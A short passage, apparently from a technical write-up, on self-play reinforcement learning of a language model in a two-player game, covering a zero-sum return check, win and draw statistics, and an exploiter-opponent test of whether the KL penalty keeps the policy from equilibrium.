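The designer adds a test that the two returns sum to zero in every episode, and forces draws, invalid replies and overlong replies to check that the test passes in each case. The crossed difference is now zero by construction. After another full run, games average 9 turns per seat, 16% are draws, and the model wins 71% of games against the frozen copy. Replies average 450 tokens, and 99% are valid.

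The KL term in the loss can still keep the policy away from equilibrium. To test for this, the designer trains a new opponent against the frozen final policy, using only the win reward. Playing each seat in half the games, the opponent wins 58% of the games that have a winner. The designer then continues training two copies of the policy, one with the KL weight halved and one with it unchanged, and trains a new opponent against each. If the new opponents win 54% against the first copy and 58% against the second, the KL term caused part of the weakness.
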